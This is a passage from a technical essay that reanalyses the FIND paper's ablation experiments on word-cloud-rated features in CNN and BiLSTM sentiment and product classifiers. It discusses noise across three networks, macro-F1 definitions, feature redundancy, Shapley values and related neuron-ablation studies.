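| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

For the CNNs, the results followed the predicted order on both tasks, whether single ranks or pairs of ranks were removed. On Yelp, removing rank A lowered the score by 0.056 and removing rank B lowered it by 0.022, while removing rank C raised it by 0.011. With only rank C left, the CNNs labelled 57.0% of the reviews correctly, not much better than chance. On Amazon, removing rank C lowered the score by 0.008, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues take to mean that even the worst-rated features had learned something useful there. They conclude that word clouds are effective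 for assessing CNN features.

The BiLSTMs on Yelp do not follow this pattern. Removing the best-rated features, rank A, lowered the score by only 0.001. Removing rank C lowered it by 0.006, and removing the middle rank, B, lowered it by 0.014. Removing ranks A and C together, twenty features in all, left a score of 0.787, slightly higher than the 0.785 after removing the ten features of rank B.

Removing two ranks at once also tests the one that remains. Rank B again came first, scoring 0.787 alone, followed by rank A at 0.769 and rank C at 0.763. Rank A alone did slightly better than rank C alone, although removing A from the full network lowered the score less than removing C. The features in rank A were therefore useful, but the networks could do without them as long as the other twenty features were there.

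On Amazon, removing single features from the BiLSTMs lowered performance in the predicted order, by 0.024, 0.019 and 0.003. The results for pairs nearly match the prediction too. Removing A and B did the most damage, as predicted. The other two pairs differ by 0.002 in macro F1, in the wrong order, but they are in the right order by accuracy (0.745 without A and C, 0.750 without B and C). The BiLSTM results are therefore compatible with the ratings on Amazon but contradict them on the other task.

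Different ranks also mattered for different product categories. Macro F1 hides this because it averages the categories' F1 scores, and a feature with little effect on the average may be quite important for one category. In the CNNs, the F1 for music fell from 0.960 to 0.827 without rank A, but stayed above 0.95 without B or without C. In the BiLSTMs, removing A or C alone left music at 0.940 or 0.946, but removing both lowered it to 0.828, presumably because each rank could compensate for the loss of the other. The F1 for office products fell most when B and C were removed, from 0.792 to 0.702.

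### Two thirds of the features for less than 5%

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also point out that on Yelp, removing two thirds of the BiLSTM features never lowered macro F1 by as much as 5%. This is correct, since the largest drop was from 0.799 to 0.763, which is 3.6 points, or 4.5% of the original score.

On Amazon, removing any of the three pairs lowered the BiLSTM's score by more than five points. Removing A and B lowered it by 8.6 points, from 0.820 to 0.734, or 10.5% of the original score. The CNNs lost far more in the same test (27.3 points on Amazon), so the BiLSTMs were still more robust on both tasks. But the finding that the BiLSTM's score barely drops when two thirds of its features are removed comes from a two-class sentiment task, and it shouldn't be generalized to all BiLSTM classifiers.

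### Small gaps and three networks

The Yelp reversal is about as large as the ordinary variation between networks. The scores after removing rank A and after removing rank B differ by 0.013. For the BiLSTMs on Yelp, the paper reports standard deviations over the three networks, rounded to two decimals, of 0.00 without rank A and 0.01 without rank B.

If we treat the two rows as separate samples of three networks each, then depending on how the standard deviations were rounded, the standard error of the gap is roughly between 0.003 and 0.009, and the gap is between 1.4 and 4.5 standard errors. With so few networks, a gap needs to be about three or four standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the reversal could be real or due to chance.

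By the same calculation, some of the results that came out as predicted are weak. For the CNNs on Yelp, the gap between removing A and removing B is larger, at 0.034, but the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.06, so the gap is less than one standard error. For the BiLSTMs on Amazon, the gap of 0.005 is also less than one standard error. Only the CNNs on Amazon show a fairly clear difference between A and B, of 0.041 with standard deviations of 0.02. Relative to the spread, the evidence that the ratings fail for BiLSTMs on Yelp is at least as good as the evidence that they separate A from B for CNNs on Yelp, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss the first as noise and accept the second.

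This calculation may be too pessimistic, because the same three networks appear in every row. If one CNN is worse than the other two, it widens the spread in each row without affecting the gap between rows. It would be better to compare removing A with removing B within each network, but the paper gives only averages. Even those differences wouldn't be conclusive, because all three would have the same sign one time in four by chance.

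Luck in the choice of test reviews is a much smaller concern. With 38,000 reviews, an accuracy of 79% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, and the accuracies without A and without B differ by 1.5 points. Removing rank B therefore almost certainly harmed these networks more than removing rank A. We don't know whether the same would be true with new networks, another sample of training reviews, or ratings from ten other workers.

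The paper tests whether the best score in each column of results is significantly better than all the others, using 1,000 random reshufflings and a 5% threshold. This test doesn't compare removing A with removing B.

### Which macro F1?

There is also a complication in the measure itself. For each class, precision is the share of the texts given that label that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of the texts in the class that got the label. F1 combines them:

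$$F_k = \frac{2 P_k R_k}{P_k + R_k}$$

One way to get macro F1 is to average the $F_k$ over the classes. Another is to average the precisions and the recalls first and then combine the two averages:

$$\frac{2 \bar{P} \bar{R}}{\bar{P} + \bar{R}}$$

Both give every class equal weight and are called "macro F1". In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) complains that researchers often rank systems by "macro" measures without making clear what they expect from those measures, and warns that the choice of measure can affect the findings.

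These are the BiLSTM results on Yelp again, with the paper's other measures and the plain mean of the two class scores.

| Removed | Negative F1 | Positive F1 | Mean of the two | Accuracy | Reported macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.810 | 0.774 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.799 |
| A | 0.810 | 0.767 | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.745 | 0.773 | 0.776 | 0.785 |
| C | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.793 |

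The second formula fits the reported macro F1 much better than the mean of the class scores, which clearly doesn't match. If the test set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the accuracy and the class scores are enough to work out the precisions and recalls. The second formula then gives 0.799, 0.797, 0.785 and 0.793, all within 0.001 of the reported values.

The second formula gives higher scores to classifiers whose errors are split unevenly between the classes. By the same reconstruction, the BiLSTMs without rank A recognised about 89% of the negative reviews and 69% of the positive ones, while those without rank C recognised about 86% and 72%. The two sets made almost the same number of mistakes, but the errors were less evenly split without A, so the formula scores those networks 0.005 higher.

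On Yelp, the best-rated features (A) mattered about as little as the worst-rated ones (C), although the first table seems to show that they mattered least. The order of the two depends on the measure. Removing C did more harm by reported macro F1 and negative F1, and removing A did more harm by positive F1. The two are 0.001 apart in accuracy and tied on the plain mean.

On every measure, removing features ranked B did more harm than removing those ranked A or C. This is the part of the reversal that needs an explanation.

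The choice of macro F1 formula changes the size of some effects for the CNNs. With only rank C left, the reported macro F1 on Yelp is 0.599, but the mean of the class scores is 0.508, because those networks missed most of the positive reviews. Measured by the mean, keeping only rank C lowered the score by about 0.20 instead of 0.13, and removing rank C raised it by 0.030 instead of 0.011. The CNN results on Yelp therefore appear to support the ratings somewhat more strongly under the mean, which is the more familiar formula.

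### How the result was explained

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the Yelp result for BiLSTMs unexpected and suggest that their word clouds may be the cause. In a footnote to the main text, they describe the BiLSTM results as less promising than those for CNNs and add that understanding the features of recurrent text classifiers is still an open problem.

They also infer that the BiLSTM features contain a lot of redundant information, because removing two thirds of them reduced performance only slightly. They don't ask whether this redundancy could also explain why removing the rank A features had so little effect, which would make that result weaker evidence against the word clouds.

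Their discussion also covers only the Yelp results. When the effects of removing features from CNNs followed the order of the ratings, they took this as confirmation that the word clouds work. The effects of removing single features from BiLSTMs on Amazon followed that order too, so by the same reasoning they are evidence for those word clouds, though probably weak evidence because the A–B gap is so small.

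### Code and later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the BiLSTM experiment, and doing so would take some effort because the code that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues released supports only CNNs. Its two worked examples also use CNNs, and the project's web pages show the CNNs' word clouds. The trained networks are available from the first author on request. According to a GitHub project listing, the last update was on 16 November 2020, the month of the paper's conference.

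Anyone repeating the BiLSTM part would therefore have to rebuild the networks, connect them to the LRP code of Arras and colleagues, decide how relevance should pass through the maximum over time, draw the clouds, and have workers rate every cloud. Removing the features is by far the easiest step because it only requires retraining a few dozen parameters.

A quicker study could still resolve much of the uncertainty by training a hundred BiLSTMs this small and removing random groups of ten features from each. That would show how much the drop in performance varies from group to group. If random groups often differ by 0.013 on Yelp, chance would be enough to explain the gap between A and B. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues report no removals of random groups.

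The first author's later work doesn't return to the question. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, survey studies in which people correct a language-processing model after seeing explanations of it. They write that the 2020 paper focused on CNNs and only "touched upon" BiLSTMs, and their overview table lists it under CNNs alone. Following citations from well-known papers and running 16 searches left them with 234 papers to check by hand, from which they selected 15. None of the other selected studies on text classification used an LSTM. Most used simpler models such as naive Bayes or logistic regression, which weigh word counts directly and have no hidden features to interpret.

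In a December 2021 talk on the survey, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, Lertvittayakumjorn also presented *FIND* as a method for CNNs. The abstract of Lertvittayakumjorn's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, describes *FIND* as a framework for debugging "simple deep text classifiers" and doesn't mention recurrent networks. *HILDIF*, a 2021 paper by Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, used BERT for natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and showed people influential training examples instead of word clouds.

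Other researchers have continued to explain recurrent classifiers, but mostly not one feature at a time. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) probably made the closest later attempt with *DeepSeer*. They argue that recurrent networks often have hundreds or thousands of hidden units, too many for people to inspect individually. Their tool instead takes the whole hidden state after each word, groups similar states, and draws the network as a diagram of these groups and the steps between them. It shows the words and phrases that typically lead to each group. The diagram keeps some word order, which the word clouds in *FIND* lose.

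In the *DeepSeer* study, 28 programmers had to describe how a recurrent classifier behaved and then find the causes of its mistakes. The study compared *DeepSeer* with LIME, a popular method that explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it. Programmers using *DeepSeer* gave more insightful descriptions and identified the causes of errors more accurately. The networks in the study used gated recurrent units, but the method needs only the hidden states and should also work for LSTMs.

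This is encouraging for debugging recurrent classifiers, but it doesn't change the 2020 result. Wang and colleagues compared what people could work out with two tools. They didn't collect people's ratings of individual hidden units and then remove those units, so their study can't show whether readable units are the ones a BiLSTM needs.

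## Redundancy: why an informative feature may not be missed

A classifier can perform just as well without a feature that responds to sensible words and counts towards the right class, because other features carry the same information. This may be why removing the rank A features had so little effect on the BiLSTMs that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained on Yelp reviews. To test this explanation, we first have to separate three quantities that researchers all call importance.

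### Contribution, loss, and loss after refitting

Let $M$ be the classifier's performance on test texts, $\mathbf{W}_{-i}$ the output weights with column $i$ set to zero, and $\mathbf{W}'_{-i}$ and $\mathbf{b}'$ the values after refitting without feature $i$. Then the three quantities are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{contribution to class } k \text{ on one text:} \quad & W_{ki}\, f_i \\
\text{loss without refitting:} \quad & M(\mathbf{W}, \mathbf{b}) - M(\mathbf{W}_{-i}, \mathbf{b}) \\
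\text{loss with refitting:} \quad & M(\mathbf{W}, \mathbf{b}) - M(\mathbf{W}'_{-i}, \mathbf{b}')
\end{aligned}$$

The contribution measures how the trained model uses the feature, and it is exactly how far the score of class $k$ falls on that text if we zero the feature's weights. But a lower score often leaves the predicted label unchanged, so a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large loss in performance.

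*FIND* reports the loss with refitting. Language researchers have measured the loss without refitting for longer. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measures the importance of words, hidden units and single numbers in word vectors by how much erasing them harms the model. It also looks for cases where erasing something helps, because these show what the model wrongly relied on.

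Without refitting, the loss depends on the value we replace the feature with. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that fixing units of an image network at their average value did more damage than fixing them at zero. In *FIND* this choice doesn't matter, because the refitted $\mathbf{b}$ can compensate for it.

### Two copies and one weaker signal

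Suppose restaurant reviews differ in two ways that matter for their class: how much they praise the food, $s$, and how much they praise the prices, $t$. Both signals have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, follow a bell curve, and vary independently. Features 1 and 2 both equal $s$, and feature 3 equals $t$. The classifier weighs them 1, 1 and 0.5 (each number is the weight for positive minus the weight for negative), so its score is

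$$f_1 + f_2 + 0.5 f_3 = 2s + 0.5t.$$

It calls a review positive when this is above zero. To keep things simple, let that always be correct.

Features 1 and 2 have the largest contributions, with an average size of 0.80 each, and feature 3 has the smallest, with 0.40. Removing a feature changes the weights on $s$ and $t$. For signals like these, the share of reviews whose label flips is the angle between the old and new pairs of weights, divided by 180 degrees.

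| Removed | Weights on s and t before refitting | Errors before refitting | Errors after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 and 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Feature 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 7.0% | 0% |
| Feature 3 | 2 and 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.5 | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Features 1 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 7.8% | 7.8% |

After feature 1 is removed, refitting doubles the weight of feature 2 and the classifier is perfect again, but refitting cannot recover $t$ after feature 3 is removed. The ranking by removal is therefore the reverse of the ranking by weight, even though the descriptions are accurate. Raters who saw word clouds full of "delicious" and "tasteless" for features 1 and 2 would be right about the words, the class, and the model's heavy reliance on both features.

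*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) describes the same case in general form. If two neurons have identical outputs, either can replace the other once the outgoing weights are adjusted. The paper also describes the opposite case, where neither neuron alone carries any information about the class but the two together determine it. A version of this can occur with a linear output layer. Suppose one feature measures praise plus review length and another measures length alone. The second carries no information about the class, but subtracting it from the first leaves only praise. Removing either feature then does harm, and removing both does less harm than the sum of the harms from removing each alone.

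Copies of a feature have the reverse effect. After refitting, removing either feature 1 or feature 2 alone causes no loss, but removing both causes a loss of 42.2 points. A joint loss greater than the sum of the single losses is therefore a sign of redundancy.

A joint loss larger than the sum of the separate losses doesn't prove that any feature is a copy of another, though. Suppose three features give equally strong evidence about the class, with independent errors. If each feature's average differs between the classes by one standard deviation of its noise, the best possible classifier is right 80.7% of the time with all three, 76.0% with two and 69.1% with one. Removing one feature lowers accuracy by 4.7 points and removing two lowers it by 11.5, more than twice as much, although no feature repeats another. The excess does show that the features can partly substitute for each other.

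### Joint and single losses in the 2020 networks

Each cell below gives the drop in macro F1 when Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues removed two ranks together, followed by the sum of the drops when they removed each rank separately.

| Removed | CNN, Yelp | CNN, Amazon | BiLSTM, Yelp | BiLSTM, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.133 / 0.078 | 0.273 / 0.129 | 0.036 / 0.015 | 0.086 / 0.043 |
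| A and C | 0.054 / 0.045 | 0.160 / 0.093 | 0.012 / 0.007 | 0.066 / 0.027 |
| B and C | 0.027 / 0.011 | 0.075 / 0.052 | 0.030 / 0.020 | 0.068 / 0.022 |

The joint loss is larger in all twelve cases, and this also holds when we use accuracy. However, several of the Yelp differences are small compared with the variation between networks, and the twelve comparisons are far from independent because they share features and networks.

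This means that the BiLSTMs have redundant features, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues inferred, but so do the CNNs. On Amazon, removing A and B together from the CNNs lowered performance by 0.273, more than the 0.129 expected from the separate losses, yet the ratings still predicted the order of the losses from single removals. So redundancy alone can't explain why the ratings worked for the CNNs but partly failed for the BiLSTMs.

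The networks differ more in how evenly they spread the information. When only one rank was left, the best and worst of the three ranks differed by 0.198 in the CNNs on Amazon, but by only 0.020 in the BiLSTMs. On Yelp the differences were 0.106 and 0.024. The three groups of ten BiLSTM features did almost equally well, roughly as we'd expect if the thirty features were noisy copies of a few signals. Because the BiLSTM ranks hardly differ in usefulness, even perfect ratings would have little to predict.

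In the Yelp reversal, the middle rank, B, probably just contained better features in these three networks, since removing it did the most harm and it performed best alone. Redundancy like that in the worked example could explain why removing rank A did almost no harm and removing B did more, if A held a strong signal that rank C also carries and B held a weaker one found in no other rank. But B alone should then have done badly, as feature 3 alone does in the example, with 42.2% errors.

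We can give duplicated features fair credit in this check by removing the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the accuracy lost when a given feature is removed. This average is called the Shapley value. In the worked example, removing feature 1 doesn't reduce accuracy if feature 2 is still there, but reduces it by 42.2 points if feature 2 is already gone. The average is 21.1 points for both features 1 and 2, and 7.8 for feature 3. Ranking the features by these averages restores the order of the weights.

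The published accuracies are enough to do this for the three ranks, because the only missing case, a classifier with no features, affects all ranks equally. For the BiLSTMs on Yelp, rank B is 1.7 percentage points ahead of rank A, which is 0.35 points ahead of rank C. For the other three sets of networks, the order is A, B, C, as expected from the ratings. Redundancy therefore explains why rank A seemed useless compared with rank C on Yelp, but it doesn't explain rank B's lead, which could still be luck because there were only three networks.

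### Class-selective units

Experiments on image networks had already raised doubts about whether easily described units matter. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective each unit was for one class,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average value on the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that is active for a single class scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0. They then removed units without refitting and recorded how much worse the network became.

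In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the loss from removing it, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading, but noted that they tested only selectivity for classes.

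Selectivity comes from a unit's values, whereas the agreement score comes from people's reading of words. But a feature whose word cloud clearly suggests one class should usually be selective, so the result is a reason for caution about *FIND* too.

Amjad and colleagues found that the result depends on comparing units from different layers. They trained 35 to 50 fully connected networks per setting and removed more and more neurons from each, in order of how informative or selective the neurons were. They confirmed that across whole networks, these measures poorly predicted how much damage removing a neuron would do. Within a single layer of ReLU networks, however, removing the most informative neurons did the most damage. Neurons in deep layers are individually informative but highly redundant, while those in shallow layers are individually uninformative but hard to replace, so ranking them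 together hides or reverses the relation found within each layer.

All thirty features in *FIND* are in one layer, so by this account we should expect a positive relation, and the CNNs showed one. Amjad and colleagues also report that the relation was weak in networks that used sigmoid instead of ReLU. This may be relevant because the BiLSTM features pass through sigmoid and tanh, while the CNN features pass through ReLU. The comparison is only suggestive, since the networks Amjad and colleagues studied were neither recurrent nor trained on text.

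They also found redundancy in the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, which has 500 neurons. They had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those were enough for full performance.

### Losses that an average hides

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring accuracy on each class separately. They used AlexNet, an image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%.

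In the last convolutional layer, removing any one of more than half of the units lowered accuracy on some class by over 10%, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1%. Removing selective units had little effect on overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but a unit's selectivity was a good predictor of the largest loss in any single class. When Zhou and colleagues removed ten units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class, that class's accuracy fell by more than 40% on average. Removing random units made almost no difference.

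With 365 classes, a much worse score on one class hardly changes the average. Yelp has only two classes, so a large loss on either would affect the average noticeably, and the separate F1 scores for positive and negative show no large drop after removing rank A. The removal could still hurt performance on one kind of review. If the rank A features include the only ones that respond to long waits, removing them might make the classifier fail on complaints about waiting, but the overall score would barely change if such reviews are rare. Checking this would require sorting the test reviews by subject and comparing the errors before and after removal.

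In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed single units from a tiny digit classifier with 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 points and affected most digits. Removing another lowered it by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1. This second unit was the easiest to interpret but far from the most important. Four of the 20 units could each be removed with almost no effect.

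Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs, without refitting. Removing a pair often did more damage than the two single removals added together, which they take as evidence that the units represent some features redundantly. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images of the digit 6, though it classified those same images correctly when only one of the two units was missing. Removing a different pair raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, which was also more than the sum of the gains from the separate removals (3.14 and 0.45 points).

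### Units in language networks

The best-known informative unit in a recurrent text network is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported in 2017. Their network had learned to predict the next character of product reviews, and this unit followed the sentiment of the text so closely that it was nearly enough by itself to classify reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later devoted a paper to it, *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*.

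Other units could carry the same information as a unit this readable, but in a less readable form. A classifier could then work without the readable unit, as in the worked example, even though people had described it correctly.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complain that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a property of a single neuron affects what the network does. The complaint is fair, and removing the neuron is the obvious check. But if removing a single unit changes little, that shows only that the unit isn't necessary. If other units carry the same information as the sentiment neuron, for example, removing it might have little effect even though the network represents sentiment and people have read the neuron correctly.

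In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ran this check on units that represent linguistic properties. They studied LSTM networks for translation and for predicting the next word, with 500 units per layer. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the units' values, and ranked the units by the size of their weights in this classifier. Then they kept only the top or only the bottom units, zeroed the rest, and tested the classifier both as it was and after retraining it on the selected units.

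According to Amjad and colleagues' summary, removing a fixed share of the neurons ranked as linguistically important harmed word tagging more than removing the same share of unimportant ones. Categories with a small, fixed membership, such as determiners and conjunctions, depended on a few neurons, while verbs and place names depended on many.

There are two likely reasons why removal agreed with the ranking here and not for the BiLSTMs on Yelp. First, the ranking came from the weights of the same classifier that the removals then tested, with no human reading in between. Second, the training method ranked redundant units close together. One of the two penalties that Dalvi and colleagues applied to the weights tends to spread weight across strongly correlated units instead of concentrating it on one. If three units carry the same information, all three tend to rank high and are removed together.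 In *FIND*, nothing keeps redundant features in the same rank. Two features with the same signal may have word clouds of different clarity, and if one lands in rank A and the other in rank C, the classifier can still use one when the other is removed.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared several ways to calculate importance without removing anything. One of their networks was a sentiment CNN with 256 filters, covering windows of three to six words. On 100 sentences, they removed filters one at a time, recorded the change in the class score before softmax, and correlated these changes with four measures:

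| Measure | Correlation with the change in score |
|---|---|
| The filter's value multiplied by the slope of the score | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| The filter's value alone | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 |

Conductance, their own measure, starts from an empty input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up how much of the change in the score passes through the filter. Internal influence averages the slope along the same path but leaves out how far the filter's value moves, so it can have the wrong sign.

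Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the 0.99 is partly an artefact, since removing one filter at a time is nearly the same calculation as taking a slope. In *FIND* the two would be exactly the same, because the slope of a class score with respect to feature $i$ is $W_{ki}$, so value times slope is the contribution $W_{ki} f_i$. The low correlation for the value alone is more useful here, because a word cloud shows what drives a feature's value, and in Dhamdhere and colleagues' network a filter's value was a poor guide to how much the score depended on it.

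Dhamdhere and colleagues also found a difference between their image and text networks. In an image network with 5,484 filters, removing an average of 3.7 well-chosen filters changed the predicted label. In the sentiment network, many filters influenced every prediction, and they call its behaviour redundant. The sentiment network was a CNN, which is further evidence that redundancy isn't limited to recurrent networks. Some of the redundancy may come from the reviews themselves, because a reviewer who disliked a meal usually says so several times, in different ways.

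### What retraining can repair

How much a network recovers after a removal depends on how much of it we retrain. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of two important layers of VGG-19, a large image network, then continued training it with some layers frozen. A single pass through the training data brought performance back to within one percentage point of the original. In one of the layers, the initial drop in performance differed by up to 30 points between removals, but the network recovered about equally well each time, so the drop before retraining barely predicted the drop that remained afterward.

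They kept removing filters and retraining until about 80% of the layer was gone, and the network still came within four points of its original performance. This retraining can change the remaining filters, so it may create new features to replace the lost ones. The refitting in *FIND* changes only the output layer, so its results show what the other features already contained, which is more relevant to whether a feature is redundant.

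The same problem arises when researchers test explanations that rank the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image. If accuracy falls when we delete the supposedly important pixels, the cause may be that the network has never seen images with holes in them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker and colleagues proposed removing inputs and training a new network from scratch on what is left, which they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They repeated the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. In a test on artificial data with known informative inputs, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the removals reached the informative ones.

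A fall in accuracy under ROAR is good evidence that the removed inputs carried information that the rest didn't. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues point out that when a set of inputs is completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. A method that correctly identifies one of two identical inputs would then look no better than a method that picked noise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR also has a persistent bias related to how blurry the importance maps are. That bias has no direct counterpart in *FIND*, since a list of thirty features has no blur, but the problem with redundant inputs applies fully.

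### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If several units carry the same signal, we can remove the signal from all of them at once. Take a vector $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1 that says how strongly each feature carries it, and subtract that part from the feature vector:

$$\mathbf{f}' = \mathbf{f} - (\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{f})\,\mathbf{v}$$

In the worked example, $\mathbf{f} = (s, s, t)$ and the signal $s$ lies along $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. Subtracting the component of $\mathbf{f}$ along $\mathbf{v}$ removes both copies of $s$ and leaves $(0, 0, t)$. The error rate is then 42.2%, and refitting cannot reduce it.

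*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) shows that removing a single unit and removing a direction can have very different effects. Oskin trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some hidden units compute explicit combinations such as "A and B" or "A and not B". One readable unit separated common function words and punctuation from content words. Switching it off changed the model's prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms), so the unit was irrelevant by that test. Removing the direction for the same distinction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. For a direction that marked sentence boundaries, the increase was 228 times as large as for a random direction.

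Oskin concludes that the units are redundant but the model uses the features they carry, so tests on redundant networks should remove directions rather than units. The ratios show that a model can do without a unit and still depend on the information in it. They need some caution, though, because removing a random direction among 768 probably has very little effect, and Oskin doesn't give the absolute losses.

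Whole blocks of these logical units behaved like the ranks in *FIND*. Removing the blocks from all layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5. Removing the same number of random ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of the joint increase would have occurred with any large removal. Oskin didn't retrain after these removals, and retraining might have repaired some of the damage.

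A test of this kind would be possible for BiLSTM text classifiers, but the direction to remove should be chosen for some particular content. Removing the difference between the two rows of $\mathbf{W}$ without refitting would give a trivial result, because every review would get the same score whatever the features had learned. To target complaints about service, for instance, one could train a linear classifier to detect them from the thirty features, remove the direction it uses, and refit the output layer. If a new classifier can still detect such complaints, another direction also carries this information, and the removal has to continue.

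Directions can have word clouds too. Apart from the small constant $\epsilon$, the relevance of a word $w$ to a direction is the weighted sum of its relevance to the features,

$$r_{\mathbf{v}}(w) = \sum_i v_i\, r_i(w),$$

so the scores that LRP has already produced are enough to draw them. People could rate these clouds, and the removals would then test the same objects that people had rated.

An even simpler test would keep the original thirty clouds, group the features whose values rise and fall together across the training reviews, and remove whole groups instead of ranks. Close copies would then be removed together, so none would remain to make up for the others. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues don't report how strongly the features correlate. If nearly all the BiLSTM features on Yelp fell into one or two groups, there would be almost nothing to rank, and we'd have to describe what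 the features have in common.

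## What a mismatch shows about the explanation

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspected that their BiLSTM word clouds were inaccurate because, on Yelp, removing the features with middling agreement scores did more harm than removing those with the highest. Their paper makes this inference in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs four premises:

1. If a word cloud describes a feature accurately, people who read it can recognise whether the feature is useful.
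2. The agreement score turns their readings into an order, from the most useful feature to the least useful.
3. Removing features and refitting the output layer measures how useful they were.
4. For the BiLSTMs on Yelp, the order by agreement score differs from the order by removal.

If all four premises hold, the word clouds were probably inaccurate. But if premise 1, 2 or 3 is false, accurate clouds could have given the same result.

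### The premises one by one

An accurate cloud shows what drives a feature, but premise 1 also requires that people can judge from it whether the feature is useful. Usefulness depends on things no cloud shows, such as the size of the output weights and what the other 29 features respond to. In defence of the premise, the experiment needed only a tendency across groups of ten, and features with clear clouds probably do tend to have larger weights.

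Premise 2 is less certain for BiLSTMs than for CNNs. Because the BiLSTM score adds the ratings of two word clouds, a feature with one perfectly clear cloud and one full of filler can rank below a vaguer feature. If many useful features have only one clear cloud, they will end up in the middle rank, B, and removing that rank will do the most harm, as it did on Yelp. Anyone with the original answers could check this by ranking the features again on the first cloud alone and repeating the removals with the new groups. They would not need new ratings.

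The usual objection to premise 3 is redundancy. But the Shapley values, which give duplicated features fair credit, still put rank B first.

For premise 4, the orders on Yelp did differ in the three networks, but we don't know whether they would differ in three more networks. On Amazon, removing single ranks gave the predicted order.

Even if all the premises hold, the evidence against the clouds is weak. If the clouds were worthless, the ranks would be random, so removing B would do the most harm one time in three, and the predicted order A, B, C would appear one time in six. If the clouds were informative, we might guess that removing B would do the most harm a fifth of the time and the predicted order would appear half the time. On those guesses, the Yelp result favours worthless clouds by 1/3 to 1/5, or about 1.7 to 1, and the Amazon result favours informative clouds by 1/2 to 1/6, or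 3 to 1. Together, the two BiLSTM results favour informative clouds by 1.8 to 1.

The odds depend on the guesses, but the Yelp result is strong evidence against the clouds only if B would almost never come first with informative clouds. The calculation also assumes that the clouds are equally good on both tasks, but they may well be better for product categories than for sentiment.

### The convolutional networks as a control

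The best reply to the first three objections is that the same procedure worked for CNNs. The CNNs' word clouds also left out the size of the weights, and their features were also redundant, yet the ratings predicted the order of the losses on both tasks. The problem must therefore be specific to the BiLSTMs, and their word clouds are an obvious candidate for the cause.

This would be a strong argument if the clouds were the only thing that changed, but several things changed at once:

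| | CNN | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds per feature | One | Two, with their scores added |
| Contents | Runs of two to four words | Single words |
| Feature values | Zero or higher | Between −1 and 1 |
| Source of the words | The window that max-pooling kept | Relevance scores, with nothing for the gates |
| Gap in macro F1 between the best and worst rank when left alone | 0.106 (Yelp), 0.198 (Amazon) | 0.024 (Yelp), 0.020 (Amazon) |

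A good explanation also has to fit the BiLSTM results on Amazon, where the word clouds had all the same properties and the order for single ranks was correct.

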